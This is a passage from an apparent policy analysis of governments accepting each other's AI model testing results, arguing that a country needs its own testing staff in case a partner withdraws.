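A government that accepts foreign results therefore needs enough staff to resume testing if the results stop. In the earlier example, each government spent 58% of its two teams' time on half of the models. If one partner withdrew, the other's workload would rise to 115% of its teams' time, and a backlog would grow. Britain is better protected than most countries because it has its own specialists and test networks. A country that joined the arrangement to avoid building a testing body would have nobody to take over the testing.
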